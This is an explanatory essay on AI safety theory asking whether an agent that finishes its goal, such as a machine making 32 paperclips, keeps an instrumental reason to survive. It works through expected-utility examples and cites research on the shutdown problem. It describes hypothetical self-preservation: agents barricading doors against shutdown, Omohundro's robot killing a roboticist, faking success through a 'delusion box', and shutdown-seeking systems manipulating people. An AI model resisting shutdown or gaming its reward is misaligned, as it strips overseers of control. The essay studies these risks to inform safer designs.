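# Whether completing its goal removes an agent's instrumental reason to survive

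## Why an agent with a goal would want to survive

In AI research, an agent is a system that has goals and beliefs about the world, and acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve its goals. According to a well-known argument, almost any sufficiently capable agent would have a reason to keep itself running, because once it stops it can do nothing more to achieve its goal. The argument requires only that the agent have a goal, so it applies even to an agent that doesn't fear death or enjoy existing. People who work on AI safety take the argument seriously because an agent with a reason to keep running also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

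The standard example in this literature is a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible, which is a goal with no natural end. Many ordinary goals do have one, such as making 32 paperclips. If that is a machine's only goal, survival is obviously useful to it while its box is half full. Once the box holds 32 good paperclips, it is much harder to see why survival would still be useful. Whether completing the goal removes the machine's reason to survive depends on what that reason was.

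### Ends, means and urges

Philosophers distinguish between valuing something as an end and valuing it as a means. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value*, explain final value as the value a thing has "for its own sake". A thing has instrumental value when it helps to get something else. For someone visiting a friend, a bus ticket has instrumental value, and the visit itself may have final value. Some things have both kinds of value. Most people, for example, value their health for its own sake and for what it lets them do.

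The same distinction applies to goals. An agent's final goals are the ends it values for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are those it pursues because they serve those ends. "Final" does not mean last in time, and an agent may never complete a final goal. For the paperclip machine, making the 32 paperclips is the final goal, while getting wire and electricity and having a working arm are instrumental goals. Survival could be either kind of goal, but the argument here does not assume that an agent values its existence for its own sake.

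An agent can have a reason to survive without having feelings about survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) traces an agent's incentive for self-preservation to its pursuit of an objective, not to any built-in instinct. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the word "drives" for the tendencies he expected advanced AI systems to have. The word may suggest feelings, but *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines a drive only as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disliked the word. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) points out that we wouldn't say people have a drive to file tax returns, even though nearly everyone in a modern society has good reason to file one, because failing to do so causes trouble that interferes with most other things they care about.

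In this argument, an agent has a reason to survive only because surviving helps it achieve its goal. That instrumental reason cannot outlast its purpose, although an urge can, as appetite sometimes does after a full meal.

### The argument from goals to survival

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, given in March 2008, reasoned that a chess-playing robot plays no more chess after someone turns it off or destroys it. Any action that lets this happen therefore rates very badly by the robot's own standards, so the robot will act to prevent it. Omohundro (2013), in the later post *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that if the robot expects a particular roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop that person permanently, even by murder, because nothing in a goal that concerns only chess counts against murder. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*,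 considers the logic simple enough for a child and reports that his nine-year-old nephew explains it to his friends.

Bostrom's version is more careful about what it assumes. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future. The machine wants 32 paperclips and has so far made ten.
2. In many of the ways the future might go, the agent, if it is still around, will be able to do things that make success more likely. The machine can bend another 22 pieces of wire.
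3. Being around later therefore raises the probability that the agent achieves the goal it has now.
4. So the agent has an instrumental reason, now, to try to be around later.

None of these steps assumes that the agent values survival for its own sake. Bostrom grants that agents with human-like motivation often seem to place some final value on their own survival, but adds that designers could build artificial agents that place none on it. Such agents would still, "under a fairly wide range of conditions", care about survival to some degree as a means to their goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

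Bostrom presents self-preservation as a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations, will tend to pursue some of the same means. Critics have mostly disputed how wide that range is. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have many final goals at once, and that some of them, such as respect for what humans prefer, could count against self-preservation. Survival can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. This is correct, so nobody can infer an agent's attitude to shutdown from just one of its goals. The objection does not apply to the paperclip machine, but only because that machine has a single goal.

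### Putting a number on the reason

Expected utility is the usual tool for working out how much "some degree" means in Bostrom's conclusion. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, which is higher the better the outcome is by the agent's own standards. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the option leads to it. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the option with the highest sum.

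Suppose the paperclip machine gets utility 1 if there are 32 paperclips and 0 otherwise. If it has a 0.9 chance of success, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. With an all-or-nothing goal like this one, expected utility equals the probability of success.

An agent's instrumental reason to survive is then a difference between two expected utilities:

**reason to survive = expected utility if the agent stays on − expected utility if someone switches it off**

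Suppose the machine has a 0.9 chance of finishing its 32 paperclips if it is left running, since it might jam. If someone switches it off now, there is still a 0.2 chance that a worker will bend the rest by hand. The strength of the machine's reason to survive is the difference between these probabilities, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same comparison between a policy of continuing to operate and a policy of accepting interruption. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, explain it in words, using a system that cares only about the number of paperclips. They write that this system has a strong incentive to preserve itself, provided it predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips if someone destroyed it. Without that prediction, the system no longer has this incentive.

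People tend to forget the second term in the subtraction. Some of what happens after the machine is switched off may still serve the goal, and the reason to survive is the full 0.9 only if none of it does.

The difference can also be negative. Suppose the machine's arm has worked loose and now mangles finished paperclips, so that its chance of success is 0.1 if it stays on and still 0.2 if the worker takes over. Its reason to survive is then −0.1, meaning it has a reason to want to be switched off. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley with the same structure. Given certain assumptions about rational preference, an agent will try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen while the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after the button is pressed.

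An agent with a large reason to survive may still not try to. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take more time than he thinks the wealth is worth and would probably fail. Likewise, if the machine can barricade the door and the barricade has an even chance of holding, building it gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The machine should build it, because that is 0.35 better than letting the worker reach the switch. But if the only material for a barricade is the wire it needs for the paperclips, and using the wire cuts its chance of success to 0.15 even when the barricade holds, it does better to leave the door open.

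Gallow also tests the general thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that we should not give better than even odds to Sia making choices that promote her own survival. Some desires favour survival and others count against it. If her only goal were to die, for instance, survival would be no use to her. This is a serious problem for predicting self-preservation without knowing an agent's goals. It is much less of a problem for the paperclip machine, because we know its goal and can calculate how much survival would help achieve it.

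Real systems may not maximise expected utility. Omohundro argued that they would come to do so, because an agent with inconsistent preferences loses resources and gets nothing in return. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility but is sceptical of arguments like Omohundro's. Sienicki and Sienicki add that finding an incentive in an idealised model does not show that a trained system will recognise or act on it. The number 0.7 describes what an ideally rational agent with this goal and these beliefs has reason to do. Finding out how closely any actual machine resembles such an agent requires experiments.

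### What the reason depends on

The 0.7 difference exists because there is work left to do, the machine can do it, and nobody else would do it as well. If any one of these changes, the difference can shrink to zero. Sienicki and Sienicki mention two such changes when they warn that continuing to operate is not necessarily useful, since "the task may be complete" or another system may take over.

The simplest condition to remove is the machine's ability to advance its goal. Suppose the machine has made ten paperclips and run out of wire, and no one will ever bring it more. The worker across the room has a separate supply, so the chance of success is now 0.2 whether the machine is on or off, and its reason to survive is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Its goal is unmet and has the same weight as before, but staying on no longer helps achieve it. If there is instead a one-in-ten chance of a delivery that would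 restore the machine's earlier 0.9 chance of success, staying on is worth 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, and the reason to survive is 0.27 − 0.2 = 0.07.

An agent has an instrumental reason to survive only if nobody else would do the work as well, so its own survival may not be what matters to it. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to act for its present goals in the future if it still has them, which gives it a reason to protect them from alteration. He calls this protection more fundamental than survival "in a sense". Humans find that odd because survival is usually one of our final goals. But software might move between bodies or duplicate itself exactly, and it need not care much which physical object continues the job. Bostrom suggests that for some purposes we might do better to identify such agents by their goals than by their bodies or memories. Continuity of the goal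 would then be a key part of what survival means for them.

An agent can lose its instrumental reason to survive well before it meets its goal. If a second paperclip machine, as good as the first and with the same goal, will take over as soon as the first is switched off, the chance of success after a shutdown rises from 0.2 to 0.9. That equals the chance of success if the first machine keeps running, so its reason to survive falls to 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, with 22 paperclips still to make.

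The successor does have to replace the first machine, though. If both could work side by side, each with an independent 0.9 chance of producing the full 32, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 0.99. Switching off the first would lower that chance to 0.9, so it would have a small reason to stay on even if the other machine were just as capable.

Omohundro gives another reason to doubt that successors remove the motive entirely. He agrees that when many copies of a system are running, the loss of any one matters less. But he expects each copy to go on protecting itself, because it will be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. Suppose the first machine is 95 per cent sure that its successor shares its goal, and thinks the chance of success falls back to 0.2 if it does not. By the formula, the expected utility of being replaced is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05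 × 0.2 = 0.865. The machine's reason to survive is 0.035, a twentieth of the original 0.7. If it could inspect its successor closely, it would have little cause for distrust and so very little reason to survive.

The remaining requirement is that the agent still has something to do. Omohundro's chess robot always meets it, because in his fullest version the robot wants to win as many games as possible and there is always another game. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) restates the example with a computer whose only purpose is to win *the* game, and concludes that the computer has a reason not to want anyone to turn it off *during* the game. The paperclip machine also has a goal it can complete, with a target of 32 paperclips. (The number comes from a footnote in which Bostrom imagines an agent that goes on testing its finished work.) Until the machine finishes the last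 paperclip, the difference between staying on and being off gives it a reason to keep running. The remaining question is what happens to that difference once the thirty-second paperclip is in the box.

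## What it takes for a goal to be finished

Whether the machine still has a reason to survive once the thirty-second paperclip is in the box depends on whether that paperclip finishes the goal. Some goals are finished at that point, and nothing that happens later can change this. Under other goals, the machine still has to look after the paperclips it has made, or the thirty-second paperclip is no more important than the thirty-first.

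### Five kinds of goal

An agent meets an achievement goal once and for all when some event happens, whereas a maintenance goal requires some state to keep holding. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car, which discards its destination once it arrives, and a thermostat, which keeps its temperature range as a goal after first reaching it.

Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, observe that much work on agent programming deals only with achievement goals and sometimes maintenance goals. The paperclip machine could have other kinds. A deadline goal concerns only what is true at or by a stated time. A recurring goal is to produce the same result at regular intervals. An open-ended goal is one that further action can always advance.

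| Kind of goal | Paperclip version | Can the machine finish it? | Can later events undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | To have made 32 paperclips | Yes, on completing the thirty-second | No |
| Maintenance | That 32 paperclips keep existing | No, unless the goal has an end date | Yes, at any moment |
| Deadline | That the box holds 32 paperclips at noon on Friday | Yes, at noon on Friday | Not after noon on Friday |
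| Recurring | To make 32 paperclips every day | Each day's batch, but never the whole goal | Not for a batch already made |
| Open-ended | To make as many paperclips as possible | No | No, but there is always more to do |

Nothing can undo the completion of the achievement goal, because the goal concerns the past. If a fire melts the paperclips on Saturday, it is still true that the machine made them.

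Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, use temporal logic to write an achievement goal for a condition φ as ◇φ ("eventually φ") and a maintenance goal for it as □φ ("always φ"). The formulas show when enough has happened to decide whether the agent has succeeded. ◇φ becomes true for good the first time φ holds. Until then, repeated failures don't make it false, since φ might still come about. A single lapse makes □φ false for good, but no period of success is long enough to make it true. So a machine with the strict goal that there should always be 32 paperclips can never finish, but it can fail permanently as soon as someone destroys one.

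Few maintenance goals are that strict. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also describe a reactive kind, in which the agent waits for things to go wrong and then fixes them. The formula is □(¬φ → ◇φ), meaning that whenever φ fails, it eventually holds again. Nothing that happens in a finite time can settle whether the agent has met this goal, because φ may always fail again and the agent may always restore it. They also mention a bounded kind, in which the agent keeps φ true until something else happens. For example, the goal of keeping 32 paperclips in the box until a customer collects them ends when the customer does so.

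Whether a machine can finish a deadline goal early depends on whether the goal must be met *by* the deadline or *at* it. A machine that has to make 32 paperclips by noon on Friday can finish on Tuesday. If a box has to hold 32 paperclips at noon on Friday, the machine can't finish early, because someone may empty the box on Thursday. Both goals end after noon on Friday, whether or not the machine has succeeded. A plain achievement goal has no deadline, so a machine that has failed for a century may still succeed.

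### One instruction, several goals

The instruction "make 32 paperclips" could express most of these goals. The person giving it may want the machine to have made 32 paperclips, or may want 32 paperclips to be there when a customer calls on Friday. If it is part of a morning routine, it may mean 32 a day. It could even express what van Riemsdijk and colleagues call a perform goal, which is a goal to carry out certain actions regardless of the resulting state of the world. An agent meets a perform goal by running a suitable plan to the end, so a machine with this goal can finish even if the wire is so brittle that every paperclip snaps as it lands.

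An order for 32 paperclips does not specify how long they must exist, but people usually understand from context that the supplier does not have to guard them forever. A utility function can omit the same detail. For example, "utility 1 if there are 32 paperclips and 0 otherwise" does not specify when there must be 32.

A machine would do much the same thing under any of these goals until it completed the thirty-second paperclip, so it would be hard to tell which goal it had by watching it work. If someone then tipped the box into a furnace, a machine with the achievement goal would have no reason to replace the paperclips, while one with the maintenance goal would start on another 32. The response of a machine with the deadline goal would depend on whether it was Friday afternoon yet.

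The claim that finishing a goal removes the reason to survive is most plausible for the achievement goal of having made 32 paperclips. If the claim fails for that goal, it is unlikely to hold for a goal that the machine can never finish.

### Four meanings of "finished"

Even with an achievement goal, someone who calls the goal finished could mean any of four things:

- The machine has in fact met the goal.
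- The machine believes that it has met the goal.
- The machine's utility has reached its maximum.
- The machine has stopped pursuing the goal.

Normally all four become true at almost the same moment, so there is little need to distinguish them. But when something goes wrong with the machine's information, some are true while others are not.

Reaching its goal doesn't change the machine's behaviour until it finds out. Suppose it has made 32 paperclips but its counter has stuck at 31. It will go on to make another. If its utility depends on how many paperclips it has really made, that utility is already as high as it can be. But the machine chooses its actions by expected utility, which it works out from its beliefs, and it believes that making another paperclip would increase its utility.

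Suppose the machine has made 31 paperclips and a worker drops a painted plastic one into the box. The counter moves to 32, and the machine believes it has finished and stops, although it has not met its goal. Its utility is at the maximum if its designers defined utility by the reading on the counter, but not if they defined it by the number of real paperclips, which is still 31.

When the fire on Saturday melts the 32 paperclips, the machine has correct information both that it made them and that they are gone. Its achievement goal was only to have made them, so "finished" still applies in all four senses. The outcome naturally feels wrong because the person who wanted paperclips now has none. A maintenance goal would have been met on Friday but would have stopped being met on Saturday.

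Agents sometimes stop without succeeding. *What is an intelligent system?* gives the examples of a vehicle whose destination lies behind a permanent obstacle and a delivery robot that learns nobody needs the package any more. An agent can also keep going after it has reached its goal. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe a version of the achievement goal under which the agent always completes its current plan, even if it comes to believe partway through that it has succeeded. If the machine plans to bend 32 paperclips and then polish them, it will polish them even though the goal was only to make them.

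### A goal that an agent can reach only once

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give an exact model of an agent with a goal that it can reach at most once. They call it the goal-seeking agent. At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation. The record of its actions and observations so far is its history, h, and its utility at the latest step of that history is:

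**u(h) = 1 if the agent achieves the goal at that step, and 0 otherwise**

Because the agent can achieve the goal only once, its utilities across all steps add up to at most 1. The paperclip machine's utility would be 0 while it made the first 31 paperclips and 1 at the step when it observed the 32nd.

The agent in this model also prefers early success. At step t, it multiplies its utility at a future step k by 2^(t−k), so success at the coming step counts in full, success one step later counts half, and success two steps later a quarter. It chooses the action with the highest expected total. Suppose the machine has a fast method with a 50% chance of succeeding three steps after the coming one, and a reliable method that is certain to succeed five steps after it. The fast method is worth 0.5 × 1/8 = 1/16 and the reliable one 1 × 1/32 = 1/32. The machine chooses the fast method, even though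 it may never make its paperclips that way.

Ring and Orseau do not discuss what this agent does after it succeeds, but one can infer it from their definitions. Since the agent can't reach the goal again, its utility is 0 at every later step. Every possible future is therefore worth 0, whatever the weights, so all actions are equally good. The agent still acts, because the model requires it to choose an action at every step. When several actions tie, it takes the one that comes first in a fixed order, like the order of words in a dictionary. If "bend wire" comes before "wait" in that order, the machine will keep bending wire forever, even though doing so no longer serves its goal.

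This inference works because the agent can never be wrong about whether it has succeeded. Ring and Orseau define its utility by its observations alone, and it has a complete record of those. But fake observations count as much as real ones. They give the agent a "delusion box", which lets it alter its observations before it receives them, and argue that it will use the box whenever faking success is quicker than achieving it. If the honest method takes n steps and the shortest convincing fake takes m observations, believing that such a box exists with probability above 2^(m−n) is enough for the agent to use it. If the machine has 22 paperclips left to make, at one per step, and a single false observation would be enough, the threshold is 2^(−21), or about one in two million.

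By the model's definition, a machine that fakes the observation has achieved its goal, even though the box holds only ten paperclips. Designers who wanted real paperclips would have to make utility depend on the paperclips themselves. The machine would then have to infer from its observations whether it had succeeded, and it could be mistaken.

The same paper describes a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step when its original code is intact. This makes its goal a maintenance goal.

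Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, similarly distinguishes episodic tasks, which end, from continuing tasks, which do not. A game of chess is episodic because checkmate ends it, while keeping a room warm is a continuing task. Researchers often represent the end of an episode as a state that the agent can never leave and in which every reward is 0. This is very close to the position of the goal-seeking agent after it succeeds. In training, though, software ends the episode and starts another, and nothing comparable happens to a machine in a workshop when it completes its thirty-second paperclip. The machine still has electricity, a working arm and perhaps some wire, and its design has to determine what it does next.

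### Rules for dropping a goal

One approach is to give the agent an explicit rule. Researchers who work on belief-desire-intention agents build programs that store an agent's beliefs, its goals and the plans to which it has committed itself, so they have to specify when the agent removes a goal from the store. An influential answer comes from Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, who wanted to make explicit the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out the formal definition of what Cohen and Levesque call a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that p if:

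1. it has chosen that p should become true later;
2. it believes that p is not true now; and
3. it will not give up this choice until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

This rule depends entirely on what the agent believes, so the machine with the stuck counter keeps its goal and the machine with the plastic paperclip drops it. In this theory, an agent is competent about a proposition if it is always right when it believes that proposition. Competence would rule out the mistake about the plastic paperclip but not the one about the stuck counter, since an agent that never believes anything false can still fail to notice something true.

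Creel and colleagues discuss Singh's objection that, on this theory, an agent can't intend to do the same thing twice in a row. An agent that has just done something can't have the persistent goal of having just done it, because it already believes that it has. They reply that repeated actions normally have different intended outcomes. A lumberjack wants each stroke of the axe to cut deeper than the one before. Similarly, a machine that has just bent a paperclip can't still have the goal of having bent one, but it can have the goal of having bent a second. This suggests that a recurring goal is best treated as a series of achievement goals, each with its own number or date.

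*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) notes that Cohen and Levesque do not analyse the "other reasons" for which an agent might abandon a persistent goal. For example, if a customer cancels an order for 32 paperclips, the machine making them has not finished and still could, but it may have no further reason to.

GOAL, a programming language for agents that de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduced in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, has a simpler rule. Unless the programmer overrides it, an agent drops a goal if and only if it believes the goal has been achieved. However, a completed part of a larger goal can become a goal again. Suppose the machine's goal is that 32 paperclips are in the box and the lid is on. While the paperclips are in and the lid is off, the machine has no separate goal about the paperclips, because it believes that part is done. If someone then tips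 them out, it again has the goal of getting 32 paperclips into the box. De Boer and colleagues compare this to a maintenance goal, but it lasts only as long as the agent has the larger goal. Once the machine believes the paperclips are in and the lid is on, it drops the whole goal and does not take it up again if someone empties the box.

The agent could be wrong when it drops a goal. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* describes agents that drop a goal they believe is impossible but may adopt it again if they later conclude they were mistaken. With a similar rule for goals it wrongly believed it had achieved, the machine could return to work when it discovered the plastic paperclip.

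Maintenance goals need a different rule, because an agent that dropped one as soon as the condition held would not maintain anything. In van Riemsdijk and colleagues' framework, the agent suspends a maintenance goal while it believes the condition holds, and reactivates it when it believes the condition has failed. The agent keeps the goal while it is suspended, so a machine standing idle beside a full box may still have the goal of keeping the box full.

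*Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) gives maintenance goals a monitoring state, in which the agent watches for trouble and can act before it arrives. Its example is a Mars rover that has to keep enough charge to get back to its base. The rover may recharge after the level has fallen too far, or reduce its activity because it predicts that the level will fall. Harland and colleagues also give such goals a "success condition", but they explain that meeting it shows only that the goal's purpose has elapsed. If the machine has to keep 32 paperclips in the box until a customer collects them, the customer's arrival is such a condition.

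Belief-desire-intention agents drop their achievement goals because their designers gave them a rule for doing so. In most of these systems, an agent whose goal is to have 32 paperclips either believes that it has them or does not, and the rule applies as soon as it believes it. An agent that maximises expected utility has degrees of belief and no separate rule for dropping goals. It will stop working on its paperclips only if no other action has a higher expected utility than stopping.

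## The argument that a finished goal leaves no reason to survive

An agent that maximises expected utility needs no rule for dropping a finished goal. If finishing the goal removes its reason to survive, its expected utility should then be the same whether it stays on or someone switches it off. The argument that the two are equal runs as follows, for an agent with a goal G.

1. The agent values its survival only as a means to G.
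2. The agent has met G.
3. Nothing that happens later can affect whether it has met G.
4. The agent has no final goal other than G.
5. So the agent's expected utility is the same whether it stays on or someone switches it off, and it has no reason to survive.

When the machine whose achievement goal is to have made 32 paperclips has made 31, it might have a 0.99 chance of reaching its goal if it stays on and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't, since the worker might bend the last one by hand. Its reason to survive is the difference, 0.79, which is more than it had at ten paperclips. Once the thirty-second paperclip is made, the machine expects a utility of 1 whether or not it stays on, so its reason to survive is 0. With an all-or-nothing goal, the reason to survive doesn't fade as the work gets done, and it can be strongest just before the goal is completed.

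Premise 3 does most of the work. Suppose the goal was to have 32 paperclips in the box at noon on Friday, and at noon there were 31. The machine has failed, nothing can change that, and its reason to survive is 0 − 0 = 0. A goal that has failed for good leaves an agent in the same position as one that has succeeded for good. Completion matters because it is the normal way for premise 3 to become true of an achievement goal. (It doesn't make premise 3 true of a maintenance goal, since someone may still empty the box.)

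Premise 1 is a special case of premise 4, because an agent that valued survival for its own sake would have a second final goal. An agent calculates expected utility from its beliefs, so it must be certain of premises 2 and 3 for the expected value of its survival to be exactly zero.

Someone might object that an agent can keep promoting a goal it has already met. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and considers accounts based on probability and on fit. The subtraction uses a probabilistic account, on which an action promotes a goal by making success more likely. Nothing can raise a probability above 1, so on this account no agent can promote a goal that has certainly been met. A critic with another account could reject the conclusion, but would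 also have to stop measuring the reason to survive by expected utility.

### Indifference

The zero means that a finished machine is indifferent, with no more reason to press its off switch than to guard it. It would have a reason to stop only if the number were negative, like the −0.1 of the machine whose loose arm was mangling its paperclips.

The machine might still resist shutdown. When the worker reaches for the switch, barring the door and leaving it open both have an expected utility of 1, so the machine has no reason to choose one over the other. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random. A machine that chose this way after finishing its goal would sometimes bar the door. If it instead broke ties by a fixed order, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent does, its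 choice would depend on whether "bar the door" came before "wait" in the list.

The effort of resisting shutdown gives the machine no reason to allow it. The machine had reason to save effort, wire and electricity only because it needed them to make paperclips, and it no longer needs them for anything.

A small change to the machine's utility function can also remove its indifference. Suppose the designers deduct 0.001 from its utility for each day's electricity. Staying on for one more day is now worth 0.999 and being off is worth 1, so the machine has a reason to stop. If they instead add 0.001 for each day on which it sweeps the workshop floor, it has a reason to stay on. Either change breaks premise 4, because the machine's utility now depends on something besides paperclips, but designers can easily make such a change by accident. An agent that maximises expected utility acts on any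 difference, however small.

A very weak reason to survive may be enough to produce serious resistance once the work is over. Before it finished, the machine needed its wire for paperclips and could spare none for a barricade. Now all the wire is spare. A barricade with an even chance of holding adds 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 to its expected utility and sacrifices nothing it values, so the machine builds one and blocks the door against the worker. It does this even though its reason to survive is now 0.001, 700 times weaker than the 0.7 it had with ten paperclips made.

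*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses theorems to argue that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often interfere with their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. The later paper explains the basic idea by comparing short and long "lives" an agent could have. If the agent is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, slightly improving the long one makes the agent prefer it and perhaps resist shutdown, while slightly improving the short one may lead the agent to seek shutdown. Thornley calls this exact indifference a "knife edge" and expects designers to achieve it only rarely.

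These theorems assume, among other things, that the agent's preferences are complete, which roughly means that a small improvement to either of two tied options always breaks the tie. But preferences can be incomplete. Thornley describes having no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, while still preferring mint with the chips to mint without them. No assignment of numbers can represent these preferences, because pistachio would have to equal two different numbers.

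Thornley proposes training agents to lack a preference between lives of different lengths, while keeping their preferences between lives of the same length. The training gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, and it has worked on simple reinforcement learning agents. A paperclip machine trained this way wouldn't give up anything to postpone its shutdown, even with 22 paperclips still to make. An ordinary agent that has completed its goal values surviving and shutting down equally, so the sweeping bonus can break the tie. Thornley's agents instead have a gap in their preferences, which means they would still have no preference if the bonus were added to one of the lives.

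### What being off is worth

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show how much can depend on what being off is worth to an agent. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but can't itself be computed, and some related agents. At each step, the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward. Its model of the world assigns probabilities to what it may receive next, and for technical reasons these may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, since an agent that receives nothing more can't act again. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent has a 0.03 chance of dying at that step.

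They prove that an agent maximising its expected reward treats death, defined this way, exactly as it would treat a state it could never leave and where every reward was 0. The designers don't have to specify that 0, because a dead agent has no further rewards to add up.

Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its true environment. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. For example, suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.6 at each of the next ten steps. Ignoring any discount for delay, staying alive is worth 6 and death is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes staying alive worth 10 × −0.4 = −4, while death is still worth 0, so the agent now takes a fatal action if it can.

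Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't affect a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour, but here it does because death has no reward to subtract from. Designers can avoid the effect by modelling death explicitly and shifting its reward along with the others.

Neither theorem covers a machine that has finished its goal. If, like Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, it gets 0 at every step after it succeeds, then staying alive and dying are both worth 0. Martin and colleagues assume that the agent always has at least one action whose value isn't zero, and leave out the other cases because they contain "no interesting decision". After meeting its goal, the machine faces only such cases. Even adding 0.01 to every reward would give it a reason to keep running indefinitely, because it would collect 0.01 per step, while subtracting 0.01 would give it a reason to die.

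Adding a constant to every utility does not give a reason to survive to a machine whose utility depends on whether 32 paperclips have been made. If the constant is 0.01, the machine's utility once the paperclips are made is 1.01 whether or not it survives, so surviving gains it 1.01 − 1.01 = 0. The argument from completion is therefore much safer for an agent whose utility depends on an outcome than for one that collects rewards while it runs.

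Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this effect. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became able to, and this might stop it from improving itself to a dangerous level. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

### An agent that wants to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Suppose such a system has utility 1 if it is eventually shut down for good and 0 otherwise, and has a 0.9 chance of being shut down for good if left to itself. If someone switches it off for good now, it gets 1 for certain, so its reason to survive is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The finished paperclip machine would be indifferent to whether the worker switched it off, but this system would prefer to be switched off.

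To get any work out of the system, its designers have to make shutdown hard to reach. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer access in return for completing tasks. The system would then make 32 paperclips in order to be shut down, whereas the ordinary machine would stay on in order to make them. If the system learned to crack the safe, it would use this dangerous ability to shut itself down.

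The proposal also avoids the question of what an agent does after it succeeds. An AI with the goal of making a thousand paperclips may still be running after making them, and may still doubt that it succeeded. A system that has shut down can't do anything more about its goal. Goldstein and Robinson add, citing Descartes, that a thinking agent may be unable to falsely believe that it has ceased to exist. These advantages depend on the shutdown being permanent. A system that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off.

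The main objection is that the system would manipulate people into switching it off. If asked for pictures of cute animals, it might produce disturbing ones so that people shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers could then try again with better incentives, such as a slow shutdown that leaves a misbehaving system almost off, with too little computing power to speed up the process. This reply seems fair for systems that people can still outwit, but Goldstein and Robinson admit that it may fail for a superintelligence.

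Training could also go wrong. A system rewarded for pressing its shutdown button may come to care about pressing the button, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button so it can keep pressing it. One suggested remedy is to use the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied.

Goldstein and Robinson compare their proposal with an earlier one by Nate Soares and colleagues, who tried to balance an agent's ordinary goals against a shutdown goal so that it would be indifferent to whether anyone pressed its shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson grant that an indifferent agent wouldn't manipulate anyone, but think the exact balance would be considerably harder to train than a plain desire for shutdown. Completing an achievement goal produces indifference without this balancing, but only once the work is over, and people may well want to switch a machine off before then.

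### A quart of milk

In one of Gallow's examples, his superintelligent agent, Sia, has the sole goal of delivering a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. She has no need to improve her own mind, invent advanced technology, hoard resources or take anyone's atoms. Gallow points out that doing any of these would be irrational, because it would delay the delivery.

Survival isn't among the means he dismisses, and Sia does need to survive until she gets back, but her hurry limits what she should do to protect herself. Suppose the milk is worth 1 if it arrives at once and loses 0.01 for each minute of waiting. If she leaves now, she takes 20 minutes and has a 0.95 chance of arriving, so her expected utility is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If she first spends ten minutes making sure that nobody can stop her, she is certain to arrive after 30 minutes, for a utility of 0.7, so she should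 leave now. Once the milk is on the table, nothing she does can make it arrive earlier, so she has no further reason to survive.

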